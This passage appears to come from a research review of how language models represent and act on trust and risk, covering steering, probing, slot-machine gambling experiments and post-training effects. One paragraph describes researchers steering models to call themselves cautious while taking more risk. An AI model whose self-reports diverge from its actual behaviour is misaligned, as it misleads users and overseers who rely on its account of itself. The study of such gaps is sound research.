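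The prompt also told the models to judge whether each account seemed trustworthy and to answer "high" or "low". The probes read the last token before this answer, so they may have picked up the word the model was about to write. The probes don't show that a model represents trustworthiness when the prompt doesn't ask about it.

Registering trustworthiness also differs from acting on it. Judging a review sincere is closer to trusting an answer than to trusting someone's goodwill, and the models in this study had nothing to send or lose. The researchers also did not intervene on the stream, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a direction can carry information without affecting the model's choices. To test whether the trustworthiness signal affects behavior, researchers could make the author of each account the receiver in a trust game, then change the signal and see whether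 the model sends a different amount.

Kumar and colleagues measured beliefs and behaviour in their retrained copies of Qwen3 32B. Using simple statements about cities and translations, they found an internal direction that separates true statements from false ones. Along this direction, each copy represented the claims about users in its own training documents as truer than the competing claims. The copies also sent different amounts in the trust game, and these differences largely remained when the researchers steered directions linked to emotion. This makes emotion a less likely cause, but they would need to change the beliefs themselves to show that the beliefs produce the behaviour.

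### Whether the choice is made there

Steering a model along a direction at one layer can change its choice even if the model doesn't normally make the choice at that layer or along that direction. The intervention can disrupt information anywhere between the prompt and the answer, or force an answer that the model would normally reach in another way.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with simpler tasks. They used steering vectors to make a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that a suitable prompt normally causes at that layer. Copying in the natural state at that layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of changing all the remaining layers too. The vectors produced the right answers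 without recreating the state that usually leads to them.

By this standard, the patching experiment with Llama 3.1 8B is the best evidence on generosity, because it used values the model itself had produced under the other prompt. It shows that certain features in the middle and later layers account for much of the effect of the word "selfish", but not what determines how much the model gives when nobody tells it to be selfish.

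The point at which researchers record the stream also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that the strongest vectors come from states just before a model acts. Zhang and colleagues recorded the stream at the last token of the prompt, right before the model wrote an amount, so their vector may work well because it contains the amount the model is about to write.

Failed steering is also inconclusive about where a behaviour is located. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) traced how five models choose between plus and minus signs in maths. In every model, the choice appeared in late layers along a single direction, but the same intervention there had success rates from 4% to 93% across the models. Gemma 3's resistance to steering in the job-search task therefore doesn't prove that the researchers looked in the wrong place.

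Stronger evidence would come from changing one step of a calculation and checking whether later steps use the new value. Shih and colleagues did this with models they had trained to track how a state changes over a series of moves. After they edited the stored state, one model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the move, the result changed to match.

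Researchers could test trust in the same way by changing the share of the money a model expects a receiver to return. Suppose an intervention raises that share from 20% to 50%. If the gift is tripled, the expected return on each dollar sent rises from $0.60 to $1.50, so a sender who cares only about money should start sending. If the gift grows by only half, the expected return rises from $0.30 to $0.75, and the same sender should still keep everything. A vector that only made the model generous, or made it write larger numbers, would raise the amount sent in both games.

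## Whether risk-taking can be located and changed inside a model

Steering risk-taking raises the same problem as steering generosity. A steered model may take more risks, or it may simply favour one letter or write larger numbers. Researchers have looked for risk-taking in single choices between gambles and in longer games where a model can lose all its money.

### Choices, prices and words

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for a risk direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They built one steering vector from the model's choices, one from the prices it would pay, and one from words.

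For the choices, they used a sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Gemma sees two gambles that pay $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. The researchers keep the gamble it picks, replace the other with a random one and ask again, 3,000 times in all. They assume that Gemma picks a new gamble, z′, over the current one, z, with probability

A = π(z′) / [π(z) + π(z′)],

where π measures how attractive it finds each gamble. If the new gamble is three times as attractive, Gemma picks it 75% of the time. Over many choices, the sequence then spends time on each gamble in proportion to π. This gives a map of Gemma's preferences without assuming a formula such as prospect theory.

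The researchers got the prices by telling Gemma it had $100 and asking for the most it would pay to play each gamble. They treat this amount as its certainty equivalent. For the words, they recorded the residual stream on terms such as "danger" and "gamble" and subtracted the average for terms such as "safety" and "caution".

The choices and prices give each gamble a score, y, but not a direction. To find one, the researchers asked Gemma to describe each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded the stream, h. They then used lasso regression, which in essence finds the weights w that minimise

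Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first part is the error in predicting the scores. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. The remaining weights, scaled to length 1, form the steering vector.

However, these scores measure Gemma's preference for a gamble, not its risk-taking. Almost anyone prefers a sure $100 to a sure $0, though neither involves risk. The vectors may therefore represent a gamble's appeal or expected value. Comparing options with equal expected values, such as a sure $50 and an even chance of $0 or $100, would isolate risk better.

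### Late layers for gambles, early layers for ratings

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices made famous by prospect theory. One was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The other two replaced these gains with losses. Adding the choice-based or price-based vector made Gemma gamble more, and subtracting it made Gemma gamble less. The word-based vector had little effect.

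The paper does not report trying random vectors or swapping the option letters, although the gamble is option A in its example prompt.

Steering worked best at layer 39 for the choice-based and price-based vectors and at layer 41 for the word-based one. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so a vector added this late passes through very few more and acts almost directly on the scores for "A" and "B". These results show where the answer is easy to change, but the preference may have formed much earlier.

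Zhu and colleagues also had Gemma rate 150 real-life risks, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, on a scale from 1 to 7. The choice-based steering vector changed these ratings most at layer 8, the price-based vector at layer 28 and the word-based vector at layer 2. They compare this pattern with evidence that people perceive things before they decide about them.

Comparing the change in ratings at layer 8 with the change in gambles at layer 39 is doubtful because the researchers fitted a separate vector at each layer, so different vectors produced the two changes. The choice-based and price-based vectors had a correlation of 0.64 at layer 41, but 0.04 at layer 10 and −0.63 at layer 1. If both represented Gemma's attitude to risk in the early layers, they should have been similar there too.

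Steering the last layer also changed how Gemma completed sentences about risky acts. It described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other thefts when the choice-based vector was added, and as "not ethical" when the vector was subtracted. These answers involve moral judgment as well as risk, so they are weaker evidence about risk-taking than the gambles.

In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, steering changed the ratings but not the gambles. The model always took the risky option, so adding a vector could not make it gamble more. Subtracting one could have reduced gambling, but the model's preference may have been so strong that a small change in the scores did not alter its choices.

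### A slot machine that keeps 10%

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated slot machine to test whether a model keeps gambling as its money runs out, which a single choice can't show. A November 2026 revision added models and controls.

The model started with $100 and could bet or quit in each round. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the amount bet, so each dollar bet returned 0.3 × 3 = $0.90 on average. A player who cares only about expected value should quit immediately. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bets of $5 or more.

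The researchers also added up to five lines to the prompt. Two told the model to set a target and to maximise its reward. The other three told it that there might be a hidden pattern, what a win pays, and how likely a win is. Each model played 50 games with each of the 32 possible combinations of these lines, for a total of 1,600 games under each betting rule.

| | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with own bets | Total staked per game with own bets | Average loss with own bets |
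|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | $128 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | $82 | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% | $177 | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% | $483 | $52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% | $570 | $60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% | $182 | $17 |

Claude went bankrupt less than half as often as Gemini but lost almost twice as much money. The expected loss is 10% of the total amount bet, and Claude bet far more in total by playing many rounds with small bets. Bankruptcy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model loses.

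The $10 rule also makes bankruptcy very unlikely. A model has to lose at least ten bets to lose $100, and the chance of losing the first ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini averaged fewer than two rounds under this rule, so it had little chance of going bankrupt.

Lee and colleagues therefore ran fairer comparisons with the same maximum bet. When Gemini's bets were fixed at $70, or whatever it had left if that was less, it went bankrupt in 20% of games. When it could choose any bet up to $70, it went bankrupt in 62%. Its average bet was smaller when it could choose ($48 compared with $65), but it played about twice as many rounds.

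In one experiment, Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the bet was fixed at $70, 5% when it chose one bet for the whole game, and 85% when it could change the bet every round. It bet again after its first loss in 18%, 45% and 100% of games, respectively. Llama's bankruptcies therefore came mainly from continuing to play rather than from large bets. The prompt may partly explain why Llama kept playing, because asking for a new amount each round invites the model to give one.

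### Odds and targets in the prompt

Only a quarter of the prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning, so in most games the model couldn't calculate the expected value. When models chose their bets, their bankruptcy rates were 5 to 8 percentage points lower with prompts that stated both than with other prompts that had the same number of added lines.

A more direct instruction had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that, by that standard, the best choice was to stop immediately. With bets of up to $70, this instruction cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to 0% and Llama's from 82% to 47%. Neither GPT model went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction.

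In a second game, models chose between three risky investments, each of which lost 10% on average, and a safe option that ended the game. Prompts that told the model to set a target raised GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate from 16% to 50%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 6% to 33% and Claude's from 21% to 42%. Gemma's rate hardly changed.

A target can make large bets sensible, even in a losing game. Suppose a player must turn $100 into $200 on the slot machine. A player who bets $10 at a time until reaching $200 or going broke has about a 25% chance of success. Betting just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything when the player has too little for that, raises the chance to about 45%. Small bets do worse because more money passes through the machine, which keeps a tenth of it on average. A model that goes bankrupt making large bets to reach a target may therefore be following its instructions well.

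But this cannot explain why models sometimes raised a target they had already reached. The four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did so more often when the prompt told them to set a target.

### Chasing losses and raising bets after wins

The first version of the paper combined three measures into an irrationality index:

I = 0.4 × aggression + 0.3 × loss chasing + 0.3 × extreme betting.

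Aggression is the average share of its balance that a model bets. Loss chasing is how often it raises its bet when it plays on after a loss, and extreme betting is how often it bets at least half of its balance. Suppose a model bets $20 of its $100 and loses, then bets $40 of the remaining $80, loses again and quits. Its aggression is (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35, its loss chasing is 1 and its extreme betting is 0.5, so its index is 0.14 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.59.

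When models chose their own bet sizes, the index ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.27 for Gemini. Across the 32 prompts, it correlated with bankruptcy at 0.77 to 0.93 in the four models of the first version. The correlation is weak evidence of irrationality, because large bets make bankruptcy more likely whatever the reason for them. Some bets also count as extreme automatically, because the smallest bet is $5 and a player with $10 left has to bet at least half of it.

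The same four models were more likely to raise their bets after wins than after losses. They raised them 14.5% of the time after a single win and 22% of the time after five in a row, while the rate after losses stayed between 7% and 10%. They also kept playing after 81% to 89% of winning streaks and 76% to 80% of losing streaks. Lee and colleagues call raising bets after wins "win chasing" and compare it with people's tendency to treat winnings as free money.

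A simple rule, such as always betting a tenth of the balance, could produce much of this pattern, because the bet would rise after each win and fall after each loss. To distinguish this rule from win chasing, researchers would need to check whether a model also bets a larger share of its balance after wins.

Some of the models' written explanations provide better evidence of loss chasing. Before betting its last $80, GPT-4o-mini wrote that a win could "help recover some of the losses". In five of the six models, such language appeared more often after losses when the model chose its own bets. But Lee and colleagues identified it by searching for phrases such as "make back", which can also occur in an argument against chasing. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to recover losses and then warns that larger bets could use up its money.

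### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022) write in *Winning and losing in online gambling* that researchers widely regard chasing losses, which means continuing or intensifying gambling after losing, as a defining feature of gambling disorder. Within one session, people can chase losses by playing longer, betting more or playing faster. Chen and colleagues studied all three in more than 10 million rounds by over 2,500 players of a commercial online game. The slot machine study covers only the first two, because a model playing by text has no comparable speed of play.

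DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, requires much more for a diagnosis of gambling disorder than chasing losses within a session. A person must show at least four of nine signs within a year, along with distress or impairment. The signs include a need to bet more for the same excitement, restlessness when cutting down, repeated failure to stop, and damage to relationships or work. A model that plays one game and keeps no memory of it has no relationships or work for gambling to damage, and nothing in the study shows that it feels excitement or craving.

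Chasing losses is the sign that fits best, but in DSM-5 it refers to returning another day to gamble after a loss. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* criticises this definition because people also chase losses within a session. If chasing within a session counts, some of the models chase losses. They keep betting after losing, sometimes raise their bets, and write about winning the money back.

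Llama bet a growing share of its balance as its games went on, but this does not show a need for more excitement. The share also grows when a player keeps its bets steady while its balance shrinks, and bet sizes do not measure excitement.

The effect of instructions is another reason to describe the results as "persistent gambling under some prompts" rather than "addiction". People with gambling disorder often keep gambling even though they know they should stop, whereas a short instruction almost eliminated bankruptcy in two of the three models that had been going bankrupt, though Llama's behaviour was more persistent. Lee and colleagues did not have people play the same machine, so it is also unclear whether the models gambled more than ordinary players would.

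### Features for stopping and continuing

In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues looked for the causes of this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 6,400 games, and Llama went bankrupt in 211 of them and quit the rest. They used sparse autoencoders on the last seven of its 32 layers to compare its internal state at the final decision in games that ended in bankruptcy and games it quit. They found that 3,365 features differed reliably between the two groups.

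The researchers then replaced individual features' values with their averages from one kind of game and observed what Llama did next. This identified 361 "safe" features, mostly in layers 29 to 31, and 80 "risky" ones, mostly in layers 25 to 28. Setting the safe features to their values from games that Llama had quit raised its rate of stopping by 28 to 30 percentage points and lowered its rate of bankruptcy by 14 points. The risky features lowered the rate of stopping by 6 to 8 points and raised the rate of bankruptcy by 12 points.

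These results do not show where Llama makes the decision, because the search did not cover earlier layers. It also selected features by their effects, so the average effects are probably overestimated. A model about to go bankrupt usually has little money left, so some "risky" features may represent a low balance rather than risk-taking.

Llama went bankrupt in 3% of games in the earlier version of the paper but in 36% in the revised version, so the details of the procedure clearly affect its behaviour.

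### Directions built from the model's own bets

The revised version addresses several of these problems in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues first used a model's balance and the number of rounds played to predict what share of the balance it would bet. They then compared the stream when the model bet much more than predicted with the stream when it bet much less. They took the difference as a direction for unusually large bets and added that direction at six consecutive layers.

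In Gemma, adding the direction raised the average bet by 4.6% of the balance for each step up in strength, far more than random directions did. Removing the direction lowered the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21% to 16% in Llama. This is stronger evidence than the earlier feature replacements because adding the direction raises bets and removing it lowers them.

The best layers were 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in Llama. The search in Gemma covered all 42 layers, including those around layer 39, where Zhu and colleagues had the most success with the same model. The two studies used different directions, and the model answered with a letter in one and a bet in the other. The middle-layer result suggests that the tendency to bet heavily forms well before the last layers, where steering may mainly override a choice the model has already made.

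A model can also contain information about its betting that does not control its bets. Sparse autoencoder features from layer 22 explained 17% of the variation in the share that Gemma bet that remained after the researchers removed what its balance and the number of rounds could predict. Adding the corresponding direction did not change Gemma's bets. When the researchers fitted the same prediction to the full stream instead, the new direction did change Gemma's bets. The autoencoder had probably lost some of the information that affects betting.

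*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting a distinction inside a model and using it to change the model's behavior, in a test related to loss chasing. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as unsold shares that have fallen in price, and less after one they have settled. The 25 models in the study did not show this pattern. On average, they bet more after larger settled losses. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction at layer 18 distinguished open from settled outcomes in 91% of new pairs of prompts. But adding or subtracting it changed the average bet by at most about 15 Swiss francs, on a scale that went up to 1,000, and most bets did not change.

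Even a direction that controls bets may not represent a general taste for risk. The direction that raised Gemma's slot machine bets made it choose risky investments less often. Lee and colleagues had predicted this from the angle between the directions for the two tasks. Seven of their ten main predictions about such transfers were correct, but they had set eight in advance as the threshold for success. In Llama, two of the three directions had the opposite of the intended effect even in the task they came from.

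### Cards, balloons and questionnaires

Lee and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, and added none from 2026 when they revised their paper. Many of the newest models choose by expected value in simple gambles, so they might refuse to play a slot machine that keeps an average of 10% of each bet, at least when the prompt states the odds and sets no target.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the internal findings on two somewhat newer open models, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B, as well as on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models decided how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. Going further could earn more but risked a loss. The models also answered two questionnaires about personality and risk-taking. The researchers steered the same middle layers in all of these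 tasks.

Steering vectors built from a model's own choices changed its behaviour in all 16 combinations of model, task and method, but hardly changed its questionnaire answers. Vectors built from descriptions of people, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure", changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none. This supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that choices give a better steering vector for gambles than words do. The vectors were also specific to the task they were built from, keeping only 7% of their effect on the other task.

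Directions built from task instructions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", changed both behaviour and questionnaire answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts linked to cues such as large quantities, these directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while directions built from choices kept 74%. Most of the apparent risk-taking produced by the instruction-based directions therefore came from pushing the model towards larger numbers.

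The researchers then combined a direction that changes behaviour with one that changes questionnaire answers, and reversed one of the two. In 69% to 89% of attempts, this made the models describe themselves as more cautious while taking more risk, or as less cautious while taking less. A bank that asked such a model about its attitude to risk could therefore get a reassuring answer while the model was making larger bets.

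## Whether training makes models cautious

Many language models turn down gambles that are worth more on average than the safe option. They may have learned this caution from human text, which is full of careful choices and warnings about risk. It may also come from post-training, when developers train a model to be a helpful assistant that avoids harm. The source matters to a bank that finds its model too cautious, because a developer can change the post-training far more easily than replace the text the model learned from.

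### Fifty models and five measures

Ouyang and colleagues tested 50 models that were available by January 2025 and asked each question 100 times. Two of their five measures are self-reports, in which the model labels itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving and rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

The other three measures are choices. In the first, the model can bet any part of $10, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it. In the second, it picks one of six options. The first option pays a certain 28, and each of the others gives an even chance of two payoffs, which are 2 and 70 in the sixth. The expected value rises from 28 to 36 over the first five options and stays at 36 for the sixth, so a risk-neutral player picks one of the last two. In the third, the model divides its money between a stock fund with an average return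 of 9.08% a year and a Treasury bond with 4.25%. A risk-neutral player puts everything in the fund.

On average, the models bet $4.30 out of $10, picked an option between the third and fourth, and put 59% of their money in the fund. These are cautious choices, although the wording of the bet is ambiguous. If winners get their stake back plus two and a half times the bet, each dollar gains about 16 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67), and a risk-neutral player bets all $10. If they get only two and a half times the bet, each dollar loses about 17 cents on average, and the same player bets nothing. Two Gemma 2 models bet nothing, but because of this ambiguity we can't tell whether they were cautious.

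Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". They have good evidence that it is stable when the stakes change. For the fund, the models' original ranking explained 73% of the variation in the new ranking when the sums were multiplied by 10, and 95% when they were multiplied by 100. For the other two choices, it explained between 45% and 64%.

The evidence across tasks is much weaker. The correlation between models' choices in the bet and the fund, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.3. It is about 0.2 for the six options and the fund, and close to zero for the bet and the six options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet $9.56 of its $10 but usually chose the second or third safest option. GPT-4o called itself risk-neutral 99% of the time but chose options as safe as Claude's. Models may be no less consistent across tasks than people, but one task is a poor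 guide to how cautious either is in general.

### Lessons in good conduct

Models that ranked safer on an outside leaderboard also tended to be more cautious, but safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in caution. The models also differ in size, training text and developer. To test for a causal link, Ouyang and colleagues trained five models on 178 short examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They examined Mistral 7B most closely, training a separate copy on each quality and another on all three.

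| | Before | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness (0–10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Bet from $10 | $5.65 | $3.62 | $4.71 | $3.77 | $1.05 |
| Option chosen (1–6) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Money in the fund (0–10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

Only the copy trained on all three qualities became more cautious on every measure, and the copies trained on helpfulness or honesty invested more in the fund. Across the five models, the researchers estimate that a 10% increase in ethics scores lowers risk-taking by 2% to 8%. This estimate is less certain than one might expect from more than 2,000 replies per task, because the replies come from only five models.

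The ethics scores are also doubtful measures of ethics. Each example offers a good and a bad answer, and Mistral originally chose the good one 47% to 56% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49% to 59%, although Meta had already trained it to avoid harm. Much of the later improvement may come from learning how the test works.

The researchers regard the caution as lasting because prompts could not remove it. The fully trained copy bet nothing and chose the second option, B, whether they told it to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. This looks more like a fixed answer than an attitude to risk, and changing the order of the options would show whether the model just favours the letter B. The copy trained only on harmlessness followed instructions well, betting $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse.

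The training may also have damaged the model. The fully trained copy's accuracy at recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%, and its score on riddles fell from 33% to 10%. Separating the effect of the ethical content from the effect of retraining a small model on a narrow set of answers would require another copy, trained on 178 examples unrelated to ethics.

The study's practical test has a similar problem. The Mistral copies read companies' earnings calls and predicted changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The average prediction fell from 0.124 before training to 0.001 after training on all three qualities. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution that could lead firms to invest too little. However, they also recorded a 0 when the model replied that a passage contained no relevant information. With the fully trained copy, at least half of the calls scored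 exactly 0, so the model may often have made no forecast.

### The same model before and after post-training

Ouyang and colleagues started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas comparing an assistant with its base model covers all of post-training. This comparison is also better evidence than one between different companies' models, because the assistant and its base model share an architecture and original training text. The original text alone therefore cannot explain a difference in their choices.

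Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, made this comparison with small Llama and Qwen models. They used a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which people score between 13 and 47. They also collected choices between pairs of lotteries and fitted a range of utility functions. If U(R) and U(S) are the expected utilities of the risky and the safe lottery, the chance of choosing the risky one is

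P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(R) − U(S)])),

where β measures how strongly the choice depends on the difference. The last column of the table shows how often the best function predicted choices that the researchers had not used to fit it.

| | No instruction | Told to be bold | Told to be cautious | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
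| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |

When given no instruction, the assistants scored 2 and 4 points lower than their base models. This is a small move towards apparent caution, but part of it may reflect less random answering. Random answers would score about 30, so a base model that often answers at random will seem fairly bold. Post-training could lower its score just by making its answers less random, without changing its attitude to risk.

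Wang and colleagues describe all six models as risk-neutral because their scores fall in the test's "average" band, but that band reflects how average people score, and average people are usually risk-averse.

Post-training had a much larger effect on how well the models followed instructions. The gap between the bold and cautious prompts was about 10 points for the base Llama and 27 for the assistant. The assistants' lottery choices were also easier to predict. The researchers suggest that the other models follow more complicated rules, but random choices would also be hard to predict. Many of the best-fitting functions lacked the shape that produces steady risk aversion, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

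They call their third group "RLHF-aligned". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The group's two models specialise in reasoning and mathematics, so they are a poor test of whether safety training makes a model cautious.

### What the comparison leaves uncertain

Comparing a base model with an assistant does not show which part of post-training caused a difference between them. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, points out that Meta's post-training combines instruction tuning, human feedback, safety filtering and training on formats, and that Meta does not release the intermediate versions. Base models also do not reliably follow a chat format, so a prompt that suits the assistant may work poorly on the base model. Researchers can give each model a suitable prompt, but then the prompts differ as well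 as the models.

Olmo 3 7B can be studied more closely because its developers released a version from each stage of training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* suggests that the first stage may be what separates conversational models from reasoning models. It also notes that Olmo's conversational version began as a copy of the reasoning version after that stage. The copy's decisiveness between described gains started at the maximum of 1,000. Training on example conversations reduced it to 309, and the two later stages, which used preferences and rewards, left it at 320 and then 215. In this model, example answers changed risky choices more than the later stages did, but they made the model less decisive, not clearly more cautious.

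### Training towards a chosen attitude

Wang and colleagues also tried to give models a particular attitude to risk. Prompts could make a model bolder or more cautious but could not set a precise level of caution. Adding examples of the desired choices to the prompt did not work, however many there were, but further training did.

They compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the desired answer. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses a preferred answer, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻, and minimises

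loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model made before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

After DPO, the models made the desired choice in 85% to 98% of new lottery pairs, compared with 58% to 97% after supervised fine-tuning. One target attitude was extremely risk-seeking, with r set to −5 in the utility function given earlier for the four-city lotteries. At that setting, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth as much as a sure $89. The models learned this attitude at least as well as the cautious ones, matching it in 94% to 98% of cases, so post-training has no built-in tendency to produce caution.

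On a questionnaire about five areas of life, training on lotteries mainly changed answers about financial risk and had less effect on answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life. This makes it more surprising that a few examples of good conduct would change Mistral's bets, and gives more reason to check that result against neutral training.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that this kind of training also works on newer Qwen and Gemma models. Training with a constitution, a written description of the character a model should have, changed their attitudes to risk far more than the simpler methods it was compared with.

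### Caution that fits the person

An assistant that advises many people needs to adjust its caution to each of them. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) proposed a Risk Disparity Score to assess whether a model's answers reflect the attitude to risk that suits a given persona. They found that models did reasonably well on simple tasks and worse on complex ones.

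An earlier version of the paper, by Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), shows where the models failed. The researchers gave 400 personas, half men and half women, to two assistant models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Llama classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. Studies of people usually find a much smaller difference. When Llama had $10 to invest as each persona, it put $6.33 into shares as a man and $5.11 as a woman, and it invested less as someone in their fifties than as someone in their twenties.

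These differences disappeared when the models compared gambles with a series of sure amounts. Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices and found almost the same values for men and women. Llama's exponent for gains was about 1.22, compared with 0.88 in the classic human estimate. It weighted losses about half as much as equal gains, compared with 2.25 times as much in people. OLMo's values were all close to 1, so its choices nearly followed expected value. The prompt stated the expected value of each gamble, which may have encouraged this.

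To correct the mismatch, the researchers used DPO to train each model to prefer statements that suited a persona, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" for a risk-seeker. They then tested each model on new personas with four combinations of attitudes. The table shows the weight given to a loss relative to an equal gain.

| Persona's attitude | Llama before | Llama after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
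|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk in gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Seeks risk in gains, avoids it in losses | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Avoids risk in gains, seeks it in losses | 0.31 | 0.13 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Avoids risk in both | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

Every change was in the right direction, and general knowledge did not suffer. But even after training, Llama gave losses less weight than gains when playing the most cautious personas. Its attitude to gains hardly changed. A person who avoids all risk should value an even chance of $100 or nothing at less than $50. Leaving aside any distortion of probabilities, Llama valued it at about $57 before training and $56 afterwards when playing such a person.

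The training labels are another problem, because they came from the model's own classification of the personas. If a model classifies nearly all women as risk-averse, training on those labels would make it treat women that way more consistently, which could make its advice worse for an individual woman.

### Assistant training or human text

The evidence that assistant training makes models cautious comes mainly from the fully trained Mistral and the two assistants' lower questionnaire scores. Huang and colleagues' Qwen models also offered less to play the St Petersburg game in about half of the comparisons after instruction training. But two other results would be unlikely if assistant training always added caution. Llama 3 8B was risk-seeking in Liu and colleagues' gambles despite its assistant training, and OpenAI's full-size models moved closer to risk neutrality between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6.

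Human text clearly has some influence on models' choices. Models copied loss aversion when Yechiam and Tarabeih described it to them, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a surge towards "Cooperate" in a base model. But base models provide little evidence about risk, because their choices are so hard to predict. Copying people also cannot explain why Llama gave losses half as much weight as gains, since people usually give losses more weight than gains.

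The results fit better with a combination of the two. Human text gives a model many attitudes to imitate, and post-training affects which one it shows by default and how readily it switches to another. That would explain why the assistants responded so strongly to instructions to be bold or cautious, and why the same training method could produce either attitude. A model could also be cautious only in the situations where it was trained to be. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when it played for tokens but strongly risk-averse when it managed teachers' pensions.
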